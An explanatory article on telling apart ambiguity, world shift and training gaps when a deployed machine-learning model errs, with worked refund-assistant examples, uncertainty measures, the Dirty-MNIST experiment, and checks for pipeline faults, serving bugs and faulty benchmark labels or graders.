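# Ambiguity, world shift and training gaps: how to tell why a deployed model is wrong

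## The three failure types and why they look the same

A machine-learning model is trained on past examples and then deployed, meaning it is used on new inputs, such as photographs to label, loan applications to score or customers' questions to answer. When a deployed model gives a wrong answer and the software around it is working correctly, the error has one of three causes. The input may not contain enough information to settle the answer (ambiguity). The world may have changed since the model was trained (world shift). Or the model could have learned the right answer in training but didn't (a training gap). Each cause needs a different repair, but all three can produce exactly the same wrong answer.

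In an invented example, an online shop trains a refund assistant in January, when its policy allows returns within 30 days. In February a customer asks, "Can I still return these headphones?" She bought them seven weeks ago but doesn't say so. In March the shop shortens the return period to 14 days. In April one customer asks to return a coat he bought 20 days ago, and another asks for a refund on a gift card she bought yesterday. The shop has never refunded gift cards, but the training data included neither that rule nor any gift-card tickets. The assistant tells all three customers, "Yes, you have 30 days", with 90% confidence, and is wrong each time.

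These failures differ in what would have made the reply right. The headphones ticket needed one more fact. Without it, even a perfect model that knew every policy the shop ever wrote would have had to guess. This is ambiguity, where the input leaves more than one answer defensible, so no model seeing only that input could be reliably right. The coat ticket does contain the date, and the reply would have been correct in January, but the customer needed a model of today's world. This is world shift, which covers any change after training in the inputs that arrive or in which answers are right for them. The gift-card ticket was also complete, and its rule is older than the assistant, so better training on the world as it stood in January would have been enough. This is a training gap, an error on a case whose answer was settled and available at training time but which the model failed to learn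 because of its data, objective or model class.

A fix for one ticket does little for the others. If the assistant starts asking for the purchase date, the headphones customer gets a correct answer, but the coat customer, who already gave his date, gets the same wrong answer as before. Retraining on April's policy corrects the coat answer, but it corrects the gift-card answer only if somebody remembers to include the gift-card rule this time.

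Whether the 90% is justified also differs between the three cases. Suppose nine in ten customers who leave out the date are still inside the return period. Then "yes" at 90% is the best forecast anyone could make from the ticket, and the headphones customer happens to be the one in ten who is outside it. For the coat, 90% was reasonable in January but is now out of date. For the gift card, it was never justified, because the model was extrapolating from shoes and kettles. The figure alone doesn't show which case applies. A model's output depends on the input and the settings it learned in training. The new policy changed neither, so the coat ticket gets the same answer in April as it would have in January.

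*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes similar cases in language models, the systems behind chatbots. In one, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model answers about cellphones. In another, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the answer is clearly one. A later reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and counted correctly, which suggests that the error came from a weakness in the earlier model rather than from the question.

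Kalai and colleagues also offer an explanation for why models state such mistakes so confidently. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they checked gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests should expect confident answers whether the model lacks a detail the customer didn't give, a fact from last month or a fact it never learned.

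### Input shift, relationship shift and the dating rule

World shift comes in two kinds. In an input shift, which statisticians call "covariate shift", the mix of inputs changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then shown only cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the right answers haven't changed. In a relationship shift, which much of the literature calls "concept shift" or "concept drift", the right answer to the same input changes, as it did for the coat. Terminology varied enough to prompt *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2011).

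Input shift and relationship shift can happen together. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls drift "pure" when the inputs change but the answers to them do not. Its example is a business whose customers' demographics change over the years. Such a business might have pure drift, or its new customers might also behave differently from old ones with the same age and income. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) splits the total change between two data sets exactly into these two shifts. The input shift is how much the input alone reveals about which data set a case came from, and the relationship shift is how much more the answer reveals once the input is known. These amounts are in bits and do not translate directly into errors. A model may perform well under a large input shift and badly under a small relationship shift.

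Errors on inputs unlike anything in the training data are harder to classify, because they could be training gaps or world shift. The error is a training gap if such inputs already occurred at training time in the population the model's makers intended it for, and world shift if they appeared later. The shop sold gift cards in January, so the gift-card error is a training gap. If the shop had introduced gift cards in March, the same reply to the same ticket would be world shift.

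This rule is a convention, and other people draw the line differently. Its closest published relative is probably in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), which separates sample selection bias, where a skewed way of collecting data makes the training set unrepresentative, from non-stationary environments, where the data changes with time or place. In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) instead use a single category, domain-shift uncertainty, for both poor coverage in the training data and the variability of the world. One of their examples of a changing environment is that plants look different after rain than after a drought. Suppose the makers of a plant classifier took all their photographs in a wet spring, and it fails in a dry August. The August pictures do differ from the training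 pictures, but droughts are not new, so if the makers meant people to use the classifier all year round, the failure is a training gap. Kalai and colleagues class the question of whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead as distribution shift, but the riddle is much older than any language model, so under this rule failing it is also a training gap.

The intended population matters when a model moves to new users. If the shop built the assistant for private customers and later opens it to wholesale buyers, errors on wholesale questions count as world shift. Those questions existed in January, but not among the people the assistant was for.

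One practical reason to care about the date is that it helps locate the missing examples. Old records probably already contain them if the failure comes from a training gap, but somebody has to start collecting examples of a new kind of input.

### Dividing up today's error

The same definitions can be used to divide a model's total error. The sum below is not a standard formula, but an adaptation of *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). In that paper, Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare three predictors: the best conceivable one, the best one that the chosen type of model can express, and the one that training produced. They hold the world fixed, and remark that even assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult if a sudden change is possible. To allow for change, the adaptation adds a second date.

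Let f be the deployed model. Let g_old be the best possible predictor for the relationship between inputs and answers at training time, and g_now the best possible predictor for the relationship today. Both see only what f sees. Test all of them on today's inputs, against today's right answers. Then:

error of f = error of g_now + (error of g_old − error of g_now) + (error of f − error of g_old)

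Everything on the right except the error of f cancels, so the equation is true by construction, and the important part is what each term represents. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 tickets in May and grades only the assistant's "yes" or "no". 200 tickets give no purchase date, and 80 of those come from customers who are past the 14 days. Another 100 concern goods bought between 15 and 30 days ago, 50 concern gift cards, and the assistant handles the remaining 650 correctly.

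| Tickets | Errors of g_now | Errors of g_old | Errors of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase date (200) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bought 15 to 30 days ago (100) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gift cards (50) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All others (650) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (1,000) | 80 | 180 | 230 |

The error of g_now, 8%, is the ambiguity term. Although g_now is the best possible predictor under today's policy, it gets 80 undated tickets wrong because "yes" is the more likely answer but not always the correct one. No model that reads only the ticket can do better on average. The difference in error between g_old and g_now, 10 points, is the relationship-shift term, which comes from applying January's policy to today's tickets. It cannot be negative, since g_now is by definition the best predictor for today. The difference in error between the assistant and g_old, 5 points, is the training term. It includes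 everything that kept f from matching the best predictor for January. The data may have been missing, as here. Training may have left the choice open between models that fit the held-out data equally well but behave differently elsewhere (underspecification). Or the type of model may have been too weak. Kalai and colleagues give the example of old trigram models, which chose each word based on the two before it. Such a model cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", although the full sentence settles it, so it must be wrong at least half the time on a balanced set of such sentences.

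The training term can be negative. Suppose the January training had another flaw as well, and the assistant refuses 70 of the 100 customers who bought between 15 and 30 days ago. Those refusals were mistakes in January but have been correct since March. The assistant now makes 160 errors, fewer than the 180 that g_old makes, so the training term is minus 2 points. The gift-card problem is as bad as before, but more accidentally correct refusals offset it in the total. A small or negative training term therefore does not prove that the training was good, and it helps to look at groups of inputs separately.

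Input shift has no term of its own. Every error in the sum is an average over today's inputs, and an input shift changes how much each kind of input counts in that average. If gift-card tickets rise from 50 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000 and every other kind shrinks in proportion, the assistant's total error climbs from 23% to about 35%, even though it is no worse on any individual ticket. The training term goes from 5 points to 20, while the other two terms shrink a little. The input shift caused the rise in errors, although each gift-card error is still a training gap.

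*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this exact for a world with two regimes. The gap between training and deployment error equals the change in a regime's share multiplied by the difference in the model's error between the regimes. For the gift cards, that is 0.15 times roughly 0.81, or 12 points. Only the second factor depends on the model. In the paper's tests, a penalty that used the true later share of crisis periods tracked the actual gaps fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.73), while one that estimated the share from training data had almost no relation to them (0.08). The formula is therefore useful for explaining a failure afterwards, but apparently not for predicting one.

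Inputs that are new since training can put world shift into the training term. Suppose the shop starts selling furniture in April, under the general return rule. January's rule already covers furniture in principle, so g_old has an answer, and the assistant's mistakes on furniture are counted in the training term. By the dating rule, those mistakes are world shift, so anyone who uses the sum has to remove such inputs from the training term before calling the rest a training gap. If the shop begins renting out tents, for which January had no rule, g_old does not exist for those tickets, and the assistant's whole excess over g_now counts as world shift.

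The sum divides today's error into parts but doesn't by itself explain how the error grew. For example, when the shop shortened the return period, more of the undated tickets fell outside it, so the policy change also increased the ambiguity term. g_now and g_old define the terms, but no one can run them on a real problem, so the terms have to be estimated separately.

### Entropy, ensembles and the two usual kinds of uncertainty

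The refund assistant's uncertainty does not reveal the cause of its errors either, because it is the same for the headphones, the coat and the gift card. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which expresses how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and one bit when two answers share it equally. The assistant splits its probability 90 to 10 in all three cases, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits each time.

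Researchers commonly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the difference with a coin and a dictionary. A fair coin will land on heads or tails, and no further study of the coin helps. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally torn over whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up. In both cases the honest probabilities are 50 and 50. More examples of the same kind shrink epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty where it is, though, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, measuring an additional feature of each case can reduce the aleatoric part. The purchase date is such a feature. (Researchers dispute whether ambiguity is then a fixed property of an input at all.)

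One way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to use an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task. The entropy of their averaged prediction equals the average of their separate entropies plus a term that measures how much their predictions differ. Researchers usually interpret the average as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic. Suppose four models answer a yes-or-no question. If each gives "yes" a probability of 50%, the total entropy is one bit, and none of it comes from disagreement. If two give "yes" 100% and two give it 0%, the averaged prediction is still 50% and the total entropy is still one bit, but all of it comes from disagreement.

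Ambiguity matches aleatoric uncertainty reasonably well. A training gap should show up as epistemic uncertainty, provided the ensemble members generalize differently to the cases missing from their data, which they may not. World shift doesn't fit properly into either category. On the coat ticket, every member of an ensemble from January has learned the 30-day rule, so they all agree on the same wrong answer. Gawlikowski and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty and assign four of them to the model, which puts real-world changes in the same class as a badly chosen network structure. Some methods, such as Prior Networks, add a third category, "distributional" uncertainty, for unfamiliar inputs.

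A model's measured uncertainty can even fall when its predictions get worse. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks across the COVID-19 disruption using conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers meant to include the right one. In the three tasks that failed worst, the share of sets containing the right answer dropped by more than 70%, yet entropy, a measure of uncertainty, also fell. The models relied heavily on one feature whose values had become unfamiliar, and their predictions were arbitrary but confident. Entropy rose in the three robust tasks, so someone monitoring only entropy would have suspected those models instead of the failing ones.

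The terms themselves also cause confusion. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the literature uses two words for many distinct quantities, and that the entropy split above is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, sometimes a very poor one. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, gives an example of the confusion. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then as large as it can be under a definition based on disagreement and near zero under one based on how many models remain possible, and both definitions are in use.

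### The Dirty-MNIST experiment

The best-known demonstration that output entropy doesn't distinguish between causes is in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021). They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nearly all MNIST digits are easy to read, so they generated ambiguous ones. They took a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds images from the codes, blended the codes of two different digits, and rebuilt an image from the blend. The result might be halfway between a 4 and a 9. Separate digit classifiers supplied the labels, in proportion to the probabilities they gave each digit, so one image could carry several labels. After filtering out junk images, the team had 60,000 ambiguous training images, which they mixed with the 60,000 ordinary ones to make Dirty-MNIST.

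The unfamiliar inputs came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of shoes, shirts and bags that the classifiers never saw in training. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random clothing picture as stranger than a random digit, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The experiment compared two scores on three networks, output entropy and the density of the model's feature space.

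| Network | AUROC, output entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| VGG-16 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.83 | 0.999 |

The AUROC of 0.84 overstates how well entropy separates ambiguous digits from clothes, because half of the test digits were clean ones, which have low entropy and are easy to tell from clothes. If entropy ranked the clean digits almost perfectly, the AUROC for ambiguous digits against clothes would be only about 0.68. The plots in Mukhoti and colleagues show these two groups overlapping heavily.

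A digit classifier has to divide 100% of its probability among ten digits, whatever the picture. For a blend of 4 and 9, it has learned to divide the probability between those two digits, so the entropy is high. But it hasn't been trained on shoes, so its probabilities for a shoe depend on which digits the shoe happens to resemble most. Gawlikowski and colleagues make the same point about a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a bird. It will very likely not answer 50–50, because the bird's features fit one class even worse than the other. The entropy for a shoe can therefore be high, low or in between, and it can differ between two networks trained on the same data. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a version of this for ensembles. If an ensemble's members disagree more about one input than another, and the total entropy is similar for both, then some members must have lower entropy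 on the input with more disagreement.

Their remedy uses the network's features, the list of numbers it computes for each image just before the probabilities. After ordinary training, they fit a bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian distribution) to the features of each digit's training images, which takes a single pass through the data. They then measure two things for a new image: its density, meaning how thickly the training clouds cover its features, and the entropy of its output probabilities. Low density means that the image is unfamiliar and its probabilities should not be trusted. When density is high, entropy distinguishes ambiguous digits from clear ones. Both measures are necessary because clear and ambiguous digits have overlapping densities.

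The LeNet row in the table shows how this can fail. Learning to tell digits apart doesn't require a network to preserve the difference between a shoe and a 7, so it may give both the same features. This is called feature collapse, and it makes density useless. The ResNet avoids it with connections that carry each block's input forward unchanged, and with spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch distances. Together these keep different images apart and similar ones close.

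Confusing the causes also wastes labels. In another test, Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and had each method pick five more at a time from a pool with sixty ambiguous images for every clean one. The classifier reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels when the method picked by density, but peaked at about 50% when it picked by entropy, because it kept choosing ambiguous images, which have high entropy but add little to training.

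The 0.999 deserves quite a lot of weight as a demonstration of the mechanism, and the dataset remains in use as a test, for instance in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). The score is not much of a guide to performance elsewhere, because shoes are very unlike digits. When the same researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with ImageNet-O as the source of unfamiliar pictures, density with a ResNet-50 scored 0.59 and entropy 0.51, which is close to guessing.

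*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) found a related weakness in language models. High uncertainty was a good sign of error on questions with one valid answer, but a weak sign on ambiguous questions, such as what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, where "anagram" and "dyslexia" are both valid. Uncertainty scores were also poor at identifying which questions were ambiguous. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, their AUROCs were 0.54 or 0.55, compared with 0.73 for a reading of the model's internal state.

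Even when density works perfectly, it shows only that an input is unfamiliar. Whether the shoe is a training gap or world shift depends on when people started sending shoes, which can't be determined from the picture. The experiment also included no relationship shift. If everyone swapped the meanings of 6 and 9 tomorrow, the images, their densities and their entropies would stay the same, but the classifier would get nearly every 6 and 9 wrong.

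## Ruling out broken pipelines, wrong labels and faulty graders

The three failure types apply only when the software around the model works. A pipeline fault, which is an error in the software that feeds, serves or grades the model, can look like any of them. If the refund assistant's lookup in the shop's order database fails, tickets reach the model without purchase dates, and its errors look like ambiguity even though the shop has the dates. If the shop adds its current policy to every ticket but an old cache keeps supplying January's text, the errors look like world shift. If a conversion step relabels gift cards as "other", the errors look like a training gap, but retraining would not fix this fault or the other two.

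Such faults are common. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who run these systems at banks, online shops and technology companies. Corrupted, stale or missing data was the dominant kind of failure and came up in six of the seven groups. One team took a few months to notice that a filter was throwing away a quarter of its data. A model still returns predictions when it receives bad data, so nothing had crashed.

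### What to save before changing anything

Restarting a server or editing a prompt can destroy the evidence, so the first step is to save it. The most important item is the exact input the model received, which may differ from what the customer typed or what the database holds. For a classifier, this is the final list of features, the numbers and categories that software computes from the raw records. For a language model, it is the full text: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier conversation, any retrieved documents and any tool results. A link to a retrieved document isn't enough, because the page may have changed.

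The record also needs the model version, its settings and the date. The date shows whether the failures began with a software update, and it also helps to tell a training gap from world shift. In focus groups run by Leest and colleagues, one participant said the team tracked its configuration versions but did not automatically match them with sudden changes in the output. For agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends also logging the grader's input, scoring instructions and decision.

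The saved cases should include both complaints and a random sample of all outputs, so that wrong answers can be compared with correct ones. A purchase date missing in 30% of the cases the model got wrong is suspicious only if it is missing much less often in the cases it got right.

Four checks come next. A computer can do most of the work in the first three, while the last needs people.

| Check | What to compare | Where a difference points |
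|---|---|---|
| Replay the logged input | The logged output and a new output from the same version and settings | The serving software |
| Rebuild the features from source | The logged input and one recomputed from the original records | The data pipeline |
| Compare model versions | Earlier and current versions on the same inputs | An update to the model, its settings or its instructions |
| Regrade a sample blind | The original verdicts and fresh ones | The labels or the grader |

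### Replaying the input

A classifier should return the same output each time it receives the same input, so a different output on replay points to the serving software. If the error recurs, the model may be responsible, but so may a persistent serving fault, and repeating the test on a separate installation can help tell which. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so testing them requires replaying each input many times and comparing how often the error occurs.

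In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three overlapping faults in the systems that serve its Claude language models, and users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic, dates the first fault to 5 August, when a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began to make unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer.

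The third fault was especially hard to reproduce. Before choosing each word, Claude's software narrows the options to the most probable ones. An approximate method for this sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. A successful replay therefore doesn't rule out a fault in the serving software. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so replaying an input on different hardware can help. It can also help to log which server handled each request.

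Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change. Error rates for each group of servers would probably have shown the routing fault earlier than an overall average, because at first more than 99% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers.

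### Rebuilding the features from source

The next check is to recompute the model's input from the original records and compare it with the logged input. The records must be as they stood at the time of the prediction, since a customer who was inactive in May may be active by June. A mismatch shows that the pipeline lost, delayed or changed something. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) proposes logging the inputs, outputs and origins of the data at each stage, so that engineers can find the stage where the error occurred.

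Many teams instead watch for changes in the overall distribution of the features. This can reveal that something changed, but not what. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, demonstrate the problem with data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers won't renew. Suppose the average recorded listening activity falls. Users may really be listening less. If so, more of them will leave, and the model may need retraining. Or a join, the operation that matches users to their listening events, may have failed because of mismatched identifiers, and the software filled the gaps with zeros. In that case, users are as active and as likely to renew as before, and engineers need to repair the join.

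The company can't simply check the model's accuracy, because it takes 37 days to find out who renewed. Until then it has to estimate performance from reference data, which are labelled cases from a period when the model's performance was known and acceptable. Leest and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- The simplest assumes that performance hasn't changed.
- Importance weighting counts some reference users more than others, so that their recorded features have the same mix as today's. The weights can come from a domain classifier, a classifier trained to tell reference inputs from current inputs.
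- Optimal transport pairs today's records with reference records in the way that requires the least total change to the features, and copies the labels across.

They simulated a real change in behaviour by giving less active users a larger share of the sample, and a failed join by setting the activity features to zero for a random half of the records. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who leave with the share of actual leavers whom the model finds. The table gives the mean error of each estimate over 30 draws.

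| What changed | No-change baseline | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Some invented numbers show why the ranking of the two methods reverses. Suppose 10% of reference users have no recorded activity and half of them leave, while 5% of the other users leave, so that 9.5% leave overall. Then the share with no recorded activity rises to 55%. The recorded activity would be identical whether those people had really stopped listening or the join had failed for a random half of users. If they have stopped listening, and are as likely to leave as inactive users were before, about 30% of all users will leave. If the join failed, only 9.5% will.

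Importance weighting assumes that people with the same recorded features are as likely to leave as before. It raises the weight of inactive users to 55% and estimates 30% in both cases, which is right only if behaviour changed. Optimal transport assumes that the users are the same and only their records have changed. It keeps the reference labels and estimates 9.5%, which is right only if the join failed. The features don't show which assumption is true. When both changes happened in the experiment, neither assumption held, and both methods did worse than assuming no change, perhaps because the two changes partly cancelled each other.

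The missing information has to come from the pipeline. Engineers can add a flag to each record that shows whether its join succeeded, a timestamp that shows how old the activity data was, and a version number for the code that computed the features. They can also store the raw inputs next to the features, to check for example whether the same payment code now produces a different payment type. With this information, Leest and colleagues recreate the fault on the reference data. If an extra 40% of today's joins failed, they make 40% of the reference joins fail in the same way. They then apply importance weighting using only data that the fault didn't affect, run the model and score it against the known labels.

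On the subscription data with missing values, the mean error in F1 fell to 0.07, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting, 0.11 for the no-change baseline and 0.16 for optimal transport. But on loan data with missing values, the no-change baseline gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

Running the same test with and without a fault also shows how much a repair would help. In a twelve-week simulation, the join that supplies user profiles failed for many users in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed payment mapping did much more harm. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity data would have lowered F1. So finding a pipeline fault doesn't prove that it caused the errors. The method also missed a sharp drop in week 8, which occurred even without the simulated faults, as the share of users leaving nearly doubled. Results in practice will probably be worse, since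 the main experiments assumed engineers had already identified every fault.

### Tracing an alert to its source

Large systems have many tables and models that feed one another, so it isn't always obvious which features to rebuild. Only two of the seven focus groups in the 2025 study by Leest and colleagues had diagrams of how data flowed from source tables to features. One team with such a diagram quickly saw which filter had shrunk its sample. A team without one spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change at the start of the pipeline.

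In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose a fuller diagram that also covers events outside the software, with arrows running from causes to effects. Each item in the diagram has a mechanism that produces it from the items before it. To find the source of a change, an algorithm swaps old mechanisms for current ones in different combinations and calculates how much of the change each mechanism accounts for.

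Suppose a company's ranking of promotional offers suddenly changes. The map of the whole system might show that the ranking model works as before but that the activity features going into it have changed. The engineers then check a more detailed map of the data pipeline. If errors in reading the raw logs account for the change, they have found the fault. If the earliest activity counts in the pipeline had already changed and no known fault explains it, the engineers use a map of the outside world to look for a cause, such as a service outage. If no known outside cause fits, the result is "cannot determine", because a hidden fault and an unrecorded outside event both remain possible. The maps are still a proposal that hasn't been tested experimentally, and they depend on detailed logs from every team involved.

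### Comparing versions and settings

If the input was right, the next step is to run the earlier and current versions of the system on the same logged inputs. If only the current version fails, the update introduced the error. An update may include new settings, instructions and surrounding software as well as a new model, so it is important to test one change at a time.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. On 4 March, the company lowered how much the model reasons by default before it answers. From 26 March, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, the company added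 a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which, combined with other prompt changes, made the model's code worse. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API had none of these problems.

At first, neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the faults. The new instruction had passed several weeks of testing before its release. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop. A log with only the user's question and the model's name would not have recorded any of the three changes.

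The software around a model can greatly affect its results even when that software has no bugs. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 did drastically better in Claude Code than in the benchmark maintainers' own software, especially after they fixed a few grading errors.

### Regrading a sample blind

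The last check is whether the output was wrong at all. A grader may be a person, a program or another model, and both the grader and the stored answers it relies on can be mistaken. If the shop updates its assistant in March but not its answer key, the grader will mark a correct refusal to the coat customer as an error.

Public benchmarks contain many such mistakes. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that annotation errors affect about 37% of the tasks in BIRD and 27% of those in Spider, two tests of turning questions into database queries. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and the corrections raised the measured accuracy of eight models by an average of 7 to 10 points.

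Automatic graders can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a specific function name that the task description didn't mention, so many valid solutions failed. The test machine can also cause failures. Anthropic found in 2026 that with tight memory limits, some agents ran out of memory while installing software, before writing any of their solution.

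A quick way to test an automatic grader is to give it a solution known to be right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this, and adds that when a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones that o3 found difficult. The audit shows that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, have flaws, but not how often wrong solutions pass. A review of failures alone can only raise the score, which is another reason to include outputs graded correct in the sample. Suppose a grader passes 900 of 1,000 outputs, and a review of the 100 failures finds that 40 were right. Accuracy now seems to be 94%, but if 45 of the passes were wrong, the true figure is 89.5%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes a benchmark audit that began with questions at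 least one strong model had got wrong, and notes that the audit could not detect defects in questions that all the models had "correctly" answered.

In blind regrading, reviewers see the input and the output but not the original verdict, the stored answer or the model's name, any of which could sway them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a partly blind review of another programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five engineers judged each suspicious task before they saw an automated analysis, though they did see the reference solution. They identified 34.1% of the benchmark's tasks as broken, compared with 27.4% for the automated review. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the main problem they found was weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

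When there are too many cases for people to regrade, models can help choose which ones to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the answers of 114 models to find wrong labels. Stronger models normally agree with the stored answer more often than weaker ones. If they agree less often, the stored answer is probably wrong. Another language model, rather than a human expert, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. The best models may also reject a stored answer because the question is ambiguous or too hard for all of them, so their disagreement alone isn't enough to show that the label is wrong.

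In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models flagged suspicious labels in a test of word meanings, and independent experts then decided which were wrong, using a two-out-of-three rule fixed in advance. The paper also suggests adding a random set of unflagged labels to the review to help estimate how many errors remain.

The choice of judge can greatly change how many label errors are confirmed. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors in a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. At least two of three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. Some of the remaining labels may not be mistakes, since people can disagree about which of two answers is better.

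## Testing whether the question has one right answer

Once the pipeline, labels and grader have passed their checks, the next step is to find out whether the input has only one right answer. Tests for world shift and training gaps compare the model's output with the right answer, and an ambiguous input has no single right answer. Such inputs are common. *Position* cites a count in which 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches were ambiguous. One example is when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country.

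One test for ambiguity is to have several qualified people answer from the same input. The other is to add the detail that seems to be missing and run the model again.

### Asking several experts

The experts should see only what the model saw. If the refund assistant received only the customer's message, the clerks who check it should get only the message too. A clerk who can open the order record will find the purchase date, and the headphones ticket will look clear. The clerks also need the current policy in front of them, or they may disagree only because some remember the old return period.

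The test has four steps:

1. Each clerk answers alone, says how likely the answer is to be right, and writes down any missing fact that could change it.
2. The clerks compare answers and explain them by pointing to particular words in the ticket or rules in the policy.
3. Anyone who misread the ticket or forgot a rule corrects the answer. Everyone else keeps theirs, even if outnumbered.
4. The group marks each remaining answer as defensible unless somebody can point to something in the ticket or the policy that excludes it.

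The clerks first answer alone because a senior or confident colleague could sway the rest. The discussion is meant to separate slips, which are ordinary label errors, from readings that a careful person could hold, and it doesn't have to end in agreement.

Suppose the headphones question arrives again in May, and five of ten clerks say "yes" and five say "no". One who said "no" thought the shop doesn't take back headphones for hygiene reasons. A colleague shows her that the policy has no such rule, and she changes her answer. The other four said "no" because the customer wrote "Can I still return these", which suggests that she bought them a while ago. Nobody can prove either these four or the other six wrong, so the ticket is ambiguous. It would be ambiguous even if only one clerk still disagreed, as long as that clerk's reading was defensible.

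### What ten votes can establish

The size of the split matters when somebody wants to know how accurate any model could be on such tickets. Votes of 6 to 4 have an entropy of

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms. An entropy of 0.67 nats is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two answers. If the split reflects the true odds, so that six in ten customers who send this message are inside the return period, always saying "yes" is the best strategy and is right 60% of the time. Saying "yes" to a random six in ten would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

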